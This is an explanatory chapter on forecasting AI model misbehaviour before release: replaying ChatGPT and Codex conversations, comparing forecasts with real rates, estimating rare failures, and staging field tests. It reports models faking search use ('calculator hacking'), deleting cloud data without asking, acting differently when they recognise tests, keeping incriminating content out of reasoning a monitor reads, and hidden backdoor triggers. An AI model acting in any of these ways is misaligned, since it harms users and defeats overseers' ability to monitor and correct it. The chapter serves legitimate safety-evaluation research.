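| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in its analysis, both of which had favoured the simulation. It does not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. The forecasts it made entirely before release didn't beat either rival at the usual 5% level.

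### The calculator miss

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers found that an automatic search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed it before release. They know of no other new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations from these launches, so the evidence that the method can find new misbehaviour comes from one case, and that behaviour was fairly common.

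Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 17 cases per million replies, but the real rate was 352 per million, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It also predicted a sixfold fall from GPT-5.2's rate, when the rate actually tripled. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

To trace such errors, the researchers ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.4's own conversations. Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate when model $X$ continues conversations from model $Y$, and $r(X)$ the real rate in use. The forecast's error then splits into two factors:

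$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}$$

The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so it would be 1 if the simulation reproduced the product perfectly. The second measures the effect of using older conversations. Errors from the two sources can partly cancel. If a faulty environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is 75% of the real rate, which is closer than it would be with either error alone.

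With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so flaws in the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator miss. The researchers suspect the main flaw was that they generated replies with different software from the real product's, and they have since fixed this.

This is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But the small effect of using older conversations was measured in a single launch, with only a few months between the two sets. Even with the same model, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more over the course of one deployment than between one model and the next. The researchers now think that using only the most recent conversations might reduce this error. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions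 during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

### Comparing one simulation with another

If the environment distorts the old and new models' rates in the same way, comparing two simulations removes much of the distortion. For harassment, for example, GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0 per 100,000, while simulations gave 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Comparing the new simulation with the old model's real rate suggests a 35% fall, while comparing the two simulations suggests a 3% fall. The real rate rose 13%, so the second estimate was much closer.

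Readers of OpenAI's safety reports can run into the same problem. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi listed large improvements in some kinds of conduct and increases in others, but thought the changes seemed to roughly cancel out overall when compared with the replayed rates.

By July 2026, OpenAI was routinely comparing simulations. It had GPT-5.6 Sol continue conversations from GPT-5.5, and it forecast about the same amount of harmful content overall. A 40% rise in prohibited sexual content and a fall of about 40% in harmful mental-health replies stood out. OpenAI used a lenient significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, so one or two such changes could easily arise by chance.

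The environment also seems to have improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonest or evasive conduct. Chance could explain most of the errors for harmful content, but not several of those for dishonest or evasive conduct.

### Does a replay look like a test?

The researchers compared real and replayed conversations, using GPT-5.2 and the three measures of recognition from the previous section:

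| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when the model is asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The standard tests were easy to spot because they had features such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called `solution.py`. When the model mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

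The match between 5.38% and 5.12% is good evidence that the prompts don't resemble tests, but weaker evidence about whether a model could detect a replay. The real and replayed conversations came from the same source, so a classifier that relies mainly on the prompt's format will treat them alike. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model continues an older model's and might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

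The other two rates are lower in the replays than in real use. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* suggests a reason: models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and these events may be more common in real use than in a replay without realistic tools.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

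Coding agent sessions are much harder to replay than chats. One session may involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Recreating those files and services exactly can be impractical, and testing an unreleased model on live systems is too risky.

OpenAI's researchers instead had a second language model write the tools' responses. They gave it four aids:

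- the original session, so that it could repeat or adapt the responses that the earlier agent had received, including failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run commands
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

The team tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 continued sessions that originally involved GPT-5.4, and a judge model compared each simulated ending with the real one. The realism win rate was 11.6% without the aids and 49.5% with all four.

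A rate near 50% could also come from a weak judge. The researchers guarded against this by alternately improving the judge's instructions and the simulator's over eight rounds. In OpenAI's next two safety reports, where GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, simulated endings won 42% and 42.6% of the time. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue its own sessions, and its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use.

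The method is probably least realistic when the new model tries something unusual, such as searching for a password, which is also when realism matters most. The original session is a good guide to a tool's response when the new model does roughly what the old one did, but it gives the simulator less information about how the tool would respond to unusual actions.

OpenAI has used the method to forecast how its agents will behave inside the company. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored employees' actual use of the model, it found increases similar in size to those it had predicted. The forecast was a success, although some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

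The next forecast was more favourable but is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for two models on the same 54,218 internal tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The close match found in chats evidently doesn't extend to every agent.

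OpenAI also compared only the tasks on which neither model showed such awareness, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra may still have had suspicions that it left out of its reasoning. The monitor also relies on that reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning includes less information that would incriminate it than Sol's does. Some of the drop may therefore reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

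### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have a developer's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, three newer models each rewrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

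Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a factor of 2.44 means a forecast of about 24 or 4, and a factor of 1.75 means about 18 or 6. For a given kind of misbehaviour, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider can therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common, but would often be wrong about which of two models is safer.

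*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Of its estimates, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That isn't surprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages. Yet the replays provoked calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the WildChat conversations predate that behaviour.

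Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonest or evasive conduct from 2.5 to 3.1 in the original three models, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. A grader can't easily tell that a model is hiding its doubts without reading its reasoning.

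Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then used GPT-5.4 to flag anything it judged misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This is odd because Petri stages extreme scenarios, while 3% of the WildChat conversations consist of a single greeting.

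The WildChat and Petri rankings may agree because everyday conduct predicts conduct in extreme situations. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as agreeing to too much. A third possible explanation is that newer models tend to do better on both measures. If either of the last two explanations is correct, a good WildChat result would be little reassurance about severe misbehaviour.

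The judge might also favour models from its own company. Repeating the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as judge hardly changed the order, but a judge from another company would have been a better check. No one has shown that WildChat predicts real rates for other companies' models as well as it does for OpenAI's. Those companies would have to run the same comparison on their own private data to show this.

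### What a close match can hide

The check after release uses the same graders and the same kinds of conversation as the forecast, so it can't reveal an error that affects both equally. Suppose the real rate of some misbehaviour is 20 per 100,000 replies. If the grader catches half of those cases and wrongly flags 5 others, the forecast and the check will both give 15, so they will agree even though both are too low. Graders may also miss more cases as models' written reasoning becomes less revealing.

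The ChatGPT study covers only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It leaves out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, other companies' products built on the models, and any conversation with an attached file. Someone with a sensitive problem may well choose a Temporary Chat, and if the model behaves worse there, neither the forecast nor the check will show it.

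Each simulation also covers only one reply. The old model wrote all the earlier ones, and the user never reacts to the new one. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but some kinds of harm may take longer to develop. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rate of replies that encourage unhealthy emotional reliance was 10.6 per 100,000, and the real rate was 32.1. Perhaps GPT-5.4's own earlier replies made such conversations more likely, but an unrealistic environment could also explain the gap.

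Old conversations can't include requests that people start making only after a new model can fulfil them. The four launches involved fairly similar chat products, so the results don't show how well the method would work after a major new ability or tool. With samples of this size, the method also can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

OpenAI holds the conversations, makes the forecasts and checks them, so outsiders depend on it to report its misses. It has published several, including the calculator miss. But OpenAI says it changed its simulation so much after GPT-5.5 that it could no longer fairly compare that model's forecasts with the real rates. Keeping a working copy of the old simulation and graders until after the check would avoid this problem.

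## Estimating failures too rare to show up in tests

A test may have thousands of trials, or occasionally millions, while people may use the product billions of times. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably miss this failure, but ten billion real prompts would trigger it about a hundred times. Deployment simulation can miss rare failures for the same reason.

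### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each use, independently, it gets through $n$ uses without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 trials with no failures, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a product used a million times a day could fail anywhere from zero to 300 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes three million trials with no failures.

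The rule assumes that the trials are independent and come from the actual pattern of use, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) emphasises. An evaluator who runs 100 prompts 100 times each has 10,000 trials, but if each prompt either always fails or never fails, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3%. The pattern of use also differs between users. If 1% of the test questions are about tax, 10,000 questions without a failure include only about 100 on tax, so the bound for an accountant who asks only about tax is 3%. If the checker detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

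### How many miles prove a car safe?

The classic calculation of this kind is about cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle's rate is no higher is

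$$n=\frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far longer, because it requires about $(1.96/0.2)^2\approx 96$ deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough evidence that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't use test-driving before release to demonstrate safety in terms of fatal crashes, and would need other methods.

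Much of the evidence since then has come from cars already in service. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million driverless miles by the robotaxi company Waymo with human benchmarks, and they later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Other researchers used insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population.

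By March 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven more than 220 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo's figures to June cover about 271 million miles and 55 fewer such crashes, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

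Deaths alone are still hard to assess. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over those 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would fall just short of establishing a lower death rate with 95% confidence. The problem is clearer in a single city such as Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes and Waymo had none, according to a company statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have no serious crashes about 30% of the time ($e^{-1.2}$). The combined figures also apply only to the roads the cars used, which Quartz (2026) describes as exclusively pre-mapped and urban.

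Simulation can supply many more miles, but its crashes have to resemble real ones. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. A rate that high is easy to measure on a test track, so the result doesn't show whether a simulator can accurately estimate the rate for a car that crashes once in a million miles.

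### Testing more where failures are likely

An evaluator who knows which uses are risky can estimate rare failure rates much more precisely with the same number of trials. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the traffic into parts, tests each separately and weights each result by that part's share of the traffic.

Suppose 1% of a product's uses are risky and fail once in 1,000 times, while the rest almost never fail. The overall failure rate is about 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. A uniform random sample of 100,000 uses would include about 1,000 risky ones and produce about one failure. With exactly one failure, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000, which is too wide to be useful. If all 100,000 trials came from the risky uses instead, they would produce about 100 failures. Multiplying the measured rate of 1 in 1,000 by the 1% share gives the same overall rate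 of 1 in 100,000, but to within about 20%.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the evaluator separates risky traffic from safe traffic. Suppose the evaluator has overlooked another 1% of traffic that also fails once in 1,000 uses. The true rate is then 2 in 100,000, but the test still gives 1 in 100,000, with the same narrow interval. Testing the supposedly safe part as well gives limited protection, because even 100,000 trials there without a failure leave an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, three times the estimate from the risky part.

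*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes an algorithm that finds risky inputs itself by repeatedly shifting its sampling towards inputs that tend to fail. It then uses importance weighting to estimate the failure rate for the original mix of inputs. For models with error rates of roughly 0.1% to 0.01%, the standard error was about 1% of the estimate. Those rates are at least ten times higher than the 0.001% error rate that "five nines" refers to. The algorithm can also miss a small group of risky inputs if it never samples any of them, because it learns from the failures it finds.

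A failure can also be rare because the model gives a bad reply to a prompt only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

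To estimate rare failures with fewer samples, researchers altered a model's internal activations to make it more likely to produce harmful replies, then sampled its replies. They weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered version. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely to produce a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

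Angell and colleagues also found that the chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on a request's exact wording. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when another user words the same question differently.

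### Extrapolating from near misses

Even if a model refuses every request in a test, some requests may have come closer to success than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast the worst case among many more queries than they test:

1. For each test query, estimate the chance $p$ that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This can mean sampling many replies, or computing the model's probability of writing one particular harmful sentence.
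2. Convert each chance into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ would exceed, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the highest values thin out in a regular way, even if the rest of the distribution is complicated.

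Here is an invented example, in which a test of 1,000 queries supplies the first two rows and the line supplies the others:

| Number of queries | $-\ln p$ for the riskiest | Chance of a bad reply to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in queries divides $-\ln p$ by 1.5. The test would probably not produce a bad reply, but the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include a query that gets a bad reply about once in 60 tries.

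Jones and colleagues tried this on model-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. For their wider set of worst-query forecasts, they report that 72% were that close and give an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. So the method is usually roughly right but sometimes very wrong. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

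Most of these experiments forecast the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a one-line recipe for chlorine gas, although a model could word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

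The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test and used the same kind of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend much further, but extrapolating from a thousand queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, and they tested at most three. Real attackers also change their requests when they see what works.

### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed how this extrapolation fails. The forecast is too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line beyond the test, and too high if they level off. The test may also contain no examples of a rare kind of query, in which case the line describes only the ordinary ones. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while the deployment set of 891 usually contained at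 least one.

Forecasts for real prompts were also wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a change in users can't explain the error.

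Schwarzer and Niekum take the unusual step of training the model until its worst failures become predictable. In two artificial settings, this reduced squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered worst-case risk. But a model can improve its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking a password later in its reply when the score covers only the first word. They checked for this in one experiment and found no leaks, though the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

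Angell and colleagues report good forecasts using their own estimates, but on an easier task. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrases into 30% for the test and 70% for deployment, so the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large and consisted mostly of rewordings of requests already in the test. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes choosing in advance the checks that any fitted tail must pass, including whether the result holds when the tail is set to begin at a different point. That seems a sensible minimum with only ten points on the line.

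Other researchers estimate the probability of a rare failure in steps. If one prompt in ten produces a very long reply, one in ten of those produces a much longer one, and one in ten of those never seems to stop, the last kind has a probability of 1 in 1,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate each step separately, concentrating on prompts similar to those that passed the previous step. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to do this for excessively long replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they assemble their prompts randomly from word fragments, and they warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in deployment.

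*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) comp, on very small models, several estimators for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. The strongest existing alternative tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was often more accurate, but they suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophe may prefer the one that overestimates.

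### Triggers that no test has tried

All of these methods need some sign of the failure, such as a few bad replies or a raised probability. A model could show no such sign, behaving perfectly until it meets a particular trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) formalizes an old argument about this problem. Suppose a safe model and an unsafe one respond identically to every input that doesn't contain the trigger. If a black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, never includes the trigger, it produces the same results for both models, and no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

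If a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs contain the trigger, an evaluator needs about $3/\varepsilon$ random tests for a 95% chance of trying it at least once. This is the rule of three in reverse. But the trigger may be far more common in deployment. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and then sold to someone who lives where it snows. With a share $\delta$ of triggers in deployment, and a difference $L$ in the rate of harm between trigger inputs and others, any estimate from $m$ random tests has a worst-case expected error of at least

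$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If a trigger appears in one in a million test inputs but in 10% of real use, and always causes harm, then a harm rate estimated from 10,000 tests has an error of at least 2.5 percentage points.

Choosing tests carefully helps find failures in conditions an engineer can anticipate, such as snow. It hardly helps with a trigger like a random string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a million guesses have a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding the right one. The string would almost never come up in ordinary use either, so it matters mainly if someone knows it and uses it deliberately. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because if the trigger is the model's belief that it is not being tested, an evaluator could run any number of recognisable tests without setting it off.

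The argument shows that a hidden trigger is possible, not that it is likely. By the same logic, no finite test can prove that a pocket calculator adds every pair of numbers correctly, yet people trust calculators because they know how engineers build them. Similar evidence about a model can greatly reduce the estimated chance of a trigger. If a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that someone planted a secret trigger in a model, ten thousand clean tests that could never have included the trigger leave that estimate at 1%. But if an inspection of the training data and the model's internals would catch 80% of such triggers and finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 0.2%.

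The difficulty is justifying the 80%. Srivastava calculates how many samples are needed when an evaluator can read the model's internal state with a probe, a small classifier that detects whether the trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time on inputs with and without the trigger, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The same formula gives about 15 billion samples for a margin of 1 in 10,000, so the method helps little with very rare failures. It also requires knowing the probe's accuracy on inputs with the trigger, which an evaluator can measure for triggers planted for practice but not for one that nobody has found.

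Srivastava also lists architectural constraints and monitoring after release among the additional safeguards. A constraint can make some estimates unnecessary. If a customer-service agent has no permission to delete accounts and the permission system works, the company doesn't need to estimate how often the model would try to delete one.

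## Field tests and checks after release

In a field test, real or recruited users try a system in its intended setting or one close to it. The test can reveal problems that earlier tests miss, but it can also harm people. One way to limit the harm is to introduce the system in stages, starting with silent running, followed by a supervised pilot and then a gradual release.

### Silent running

In silent running, a system receives live inputs and records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. The company with the customer-service assistant could have it draft a reply to every incoming message while staff keep answering customers themselves. This would show the company how the assistant handles current questions, real account data and tools that sometimes fail.

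Customers never see the drafts in a silent run, so the company doesn't learn how they would react. In the invented example, a silent run could measure the 74% of questions answered correctly but not the 60% of problems solved. It also tests only one reply at a time, because the customer's next message responds to what the staff wrote. If the system is an agent, the company has to block or simulate actions such as refunds, so the run is still partly artificial.

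Silent running works better for systems that produce a score than for those that hold a conversation. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model this way at Mass General Brigham. Such a trial measures how well the model ranks patients, but not whether nurses would act on its alerts or whether patients would benefit.

Once alerts go live, the accuracy of the model's ranking becomes harder to measure. Suppose 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without an alert, and the model flags 600 of them early. In a silent run, where staff don't see the alerts, it catches 60% of cases. Once staff see the alerts and treat the flagged patients, 200 of them never develop sepsis. The records then show 800 cases, of which the model flagged 400, so it seems to catch only 50%, and the 200 patients who avoided sepsis count as false alarms. A hospital therefore needs the silent-run figures as a baseline and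 needs to judge the live system by patient outcomes.

### A supervised pilot

In a supervised pilot, a person checks each output and can correct or stop it before it reaches real users. This adds evidence of how users and staff react. However, users see the outputs only after any corrections, and the pilot site may have volunteered because its staff were keen on the project.

The reviewers' corrections also provide a record of the system's mistakes, as long as the reviewers stay alert. Suppose 26% of the assistant's drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. They correct 23.4% of drafts, and 2.6% reach customers with an error. If the reviewers come to trust the assistant and catch only 60%, they correct just 15.6% of drafts. The assistant seems to have improved, but 10.4% of drafts now reach customers with an error. A second person who rechecks a random sample of approved drafts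 would notice this increase.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the company drops the routine review and lets the system serve a small share of users, then a larger one. A comparison group makes the results interpretable. If the company only compares December with November, the Christmas rush may explain any change. Randomly assigning customers to the assistant or to staff removes that problem. With 1,000 conversations in each group and about 60% of problems solved, the margin of error on the difference is roughly ±4.3 points, so the company could easily miss a smaller loss.

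The company should write down in advance what result will make it stop. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the company tests each week's results separately at the 5% level, a harmless system has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A 0.5% level keeps that chance just under 5%, but it also delays the response to a real problem. For serious harm, such as paying refunds to the wrong people, stopping after a single confirmed case may be worth the false alarms.

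Even a well-run staged release differs from full use. While the assistant serves 5% of customers, the existing staff can easily take over the conversations it fails to resolve. If the company later uses the assistant for everyone and cuts its staff, customers who need a person will wait longer, and no comparison at the 5% stage could have measured that delay. The early stages also involve too few people to reveal rare failures.

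### NIST's ARIA pilot

Recruited people can field-test a product before it has customers. NIST included such a test in the pilot of its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to plan a meal, plan a trip or discuss a TV series without giving away the plot.

These tasks are stand-ins for more serious ones. The programme's draft plan, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), uses TV spoilers to represent dangerous information that a model should withhold. This lets NIST run the test without exposing anyone to the danger. But developers put a lot of work into making models refuse dangerous requests and probably very little into making them withhold spoilers, so how well a model withholds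 spoilers may be a poor guide to how well it withholds dangerous information.

Every application went through three kinds of testing:

- Model testing used a short script. The meal planner's had eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.
- Red teaming asked people to make the application break its rules. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did.
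- Field testing asked people to imagine that they wanted, say, a recipe, and to chat until they had what they needed. They then rated the experience in a questionnaire.

Seven annotators labelled 508 of the resulting dialogues. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combined their labels with the testers' own ratings. It converted every answer to a risk score from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst, and summarised the answers to each question. It then averaged across questions, separately for annotators and testers, except that it took the median for field testers' ratings. The score for red teaming or field testing is the average of the annotators' figure and the testers' figure. Model testing has only annotators. The overall score is the highest of the three. NIST (2025) gives these examples:

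| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns describe different applications doing different tasks, so NIST warns against comparing them. The scores also have no margins of error.

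The meal planner did much worse on the script than in the field test. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons: field testers missed faults that annotators would notice, the application copes badly with single scripted prompts, or the script doesn't resemble real use. The first reason probably explains little, because NIST's detailed scores show that annotators also found fewer faults in the field dialogues. On the five questions they answered about both kinds of dialogue, their average was 6.30 for the script and 2.84 for the field test. The script's high score also comes from only a few prompts, but it determined the overall score, because the overall score is the highest of the three.

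Annotators and testers may also disagree because they are answering different questions. The TV guide's field testers typically gave the best possible answer when asked whether it had revealed spoilers, while annotators gave it a risk score of 3.26 for breaking its rules. But NIST also counts withholding information that an application should have given as a violation. Annotators would penalize this, but testers' answers to a question about spoilers wouldn't show it.

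Across the three examples, Greenberg and colleagues found that most judgments were favourable, with recurring complaints about unnatural dialogue, superfluous content and broken rules. Across the whole pilot, annotators recorded a violation in 185 of the 630 cases where they answered yes or no (29%), and in 49 of 267 (18%) in a set that NIST labels "calibrated". Neither percentage is an estimate of how often violations would happen in use, because some of the dialogues come from people who were trying to cause them.

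The field testers only partly resembled real users. They chose their own TV series, diets and destinations, which adds more variety than a script would. But there were only 19 of them, and the *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* told them that NIST would log their conversations and that they should behave as they normally would. They also had little at stake. The questionnaire asked how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but they didn't have to do either, so they didn't face the consequences of errors such as a nonexistent flight connection. The applications kept no information about users between sessions, so the pilot couldn't show how people's habits change over weeks of use.

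Schwartz and colleagues call the conditions "quasi-real world", which seems fair. They planned for later evaluations to be much larger. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for other evaluators who want to use the approach.

### Rules for real-world tests in the EU

The law may limit what an evaluator can do in tests that involve members of the public. Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers tests of high-risk systems outside regulatory sandboxes, which are test programmes supervised by authorities. It applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to products under certain EU safety laws. The provider needs a plan that sets out the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring.

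An amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026 according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added *Article 60a* to the EU AI Act. Under this article, member states may also allow tests of a second group of products, which includes cars. States that do so must adopt a framework for these tests, so a test that is possible in one country may not be possible in another.

Participants must give informed consent. Under *Article 60*, they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can ask the provider to delete their personal data immediately. Suitably qualified people must oversee the test. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Real-World Testing (Article 60)*, a compliance company's guide, gives a time limit of six months, with one extension of up to six more.

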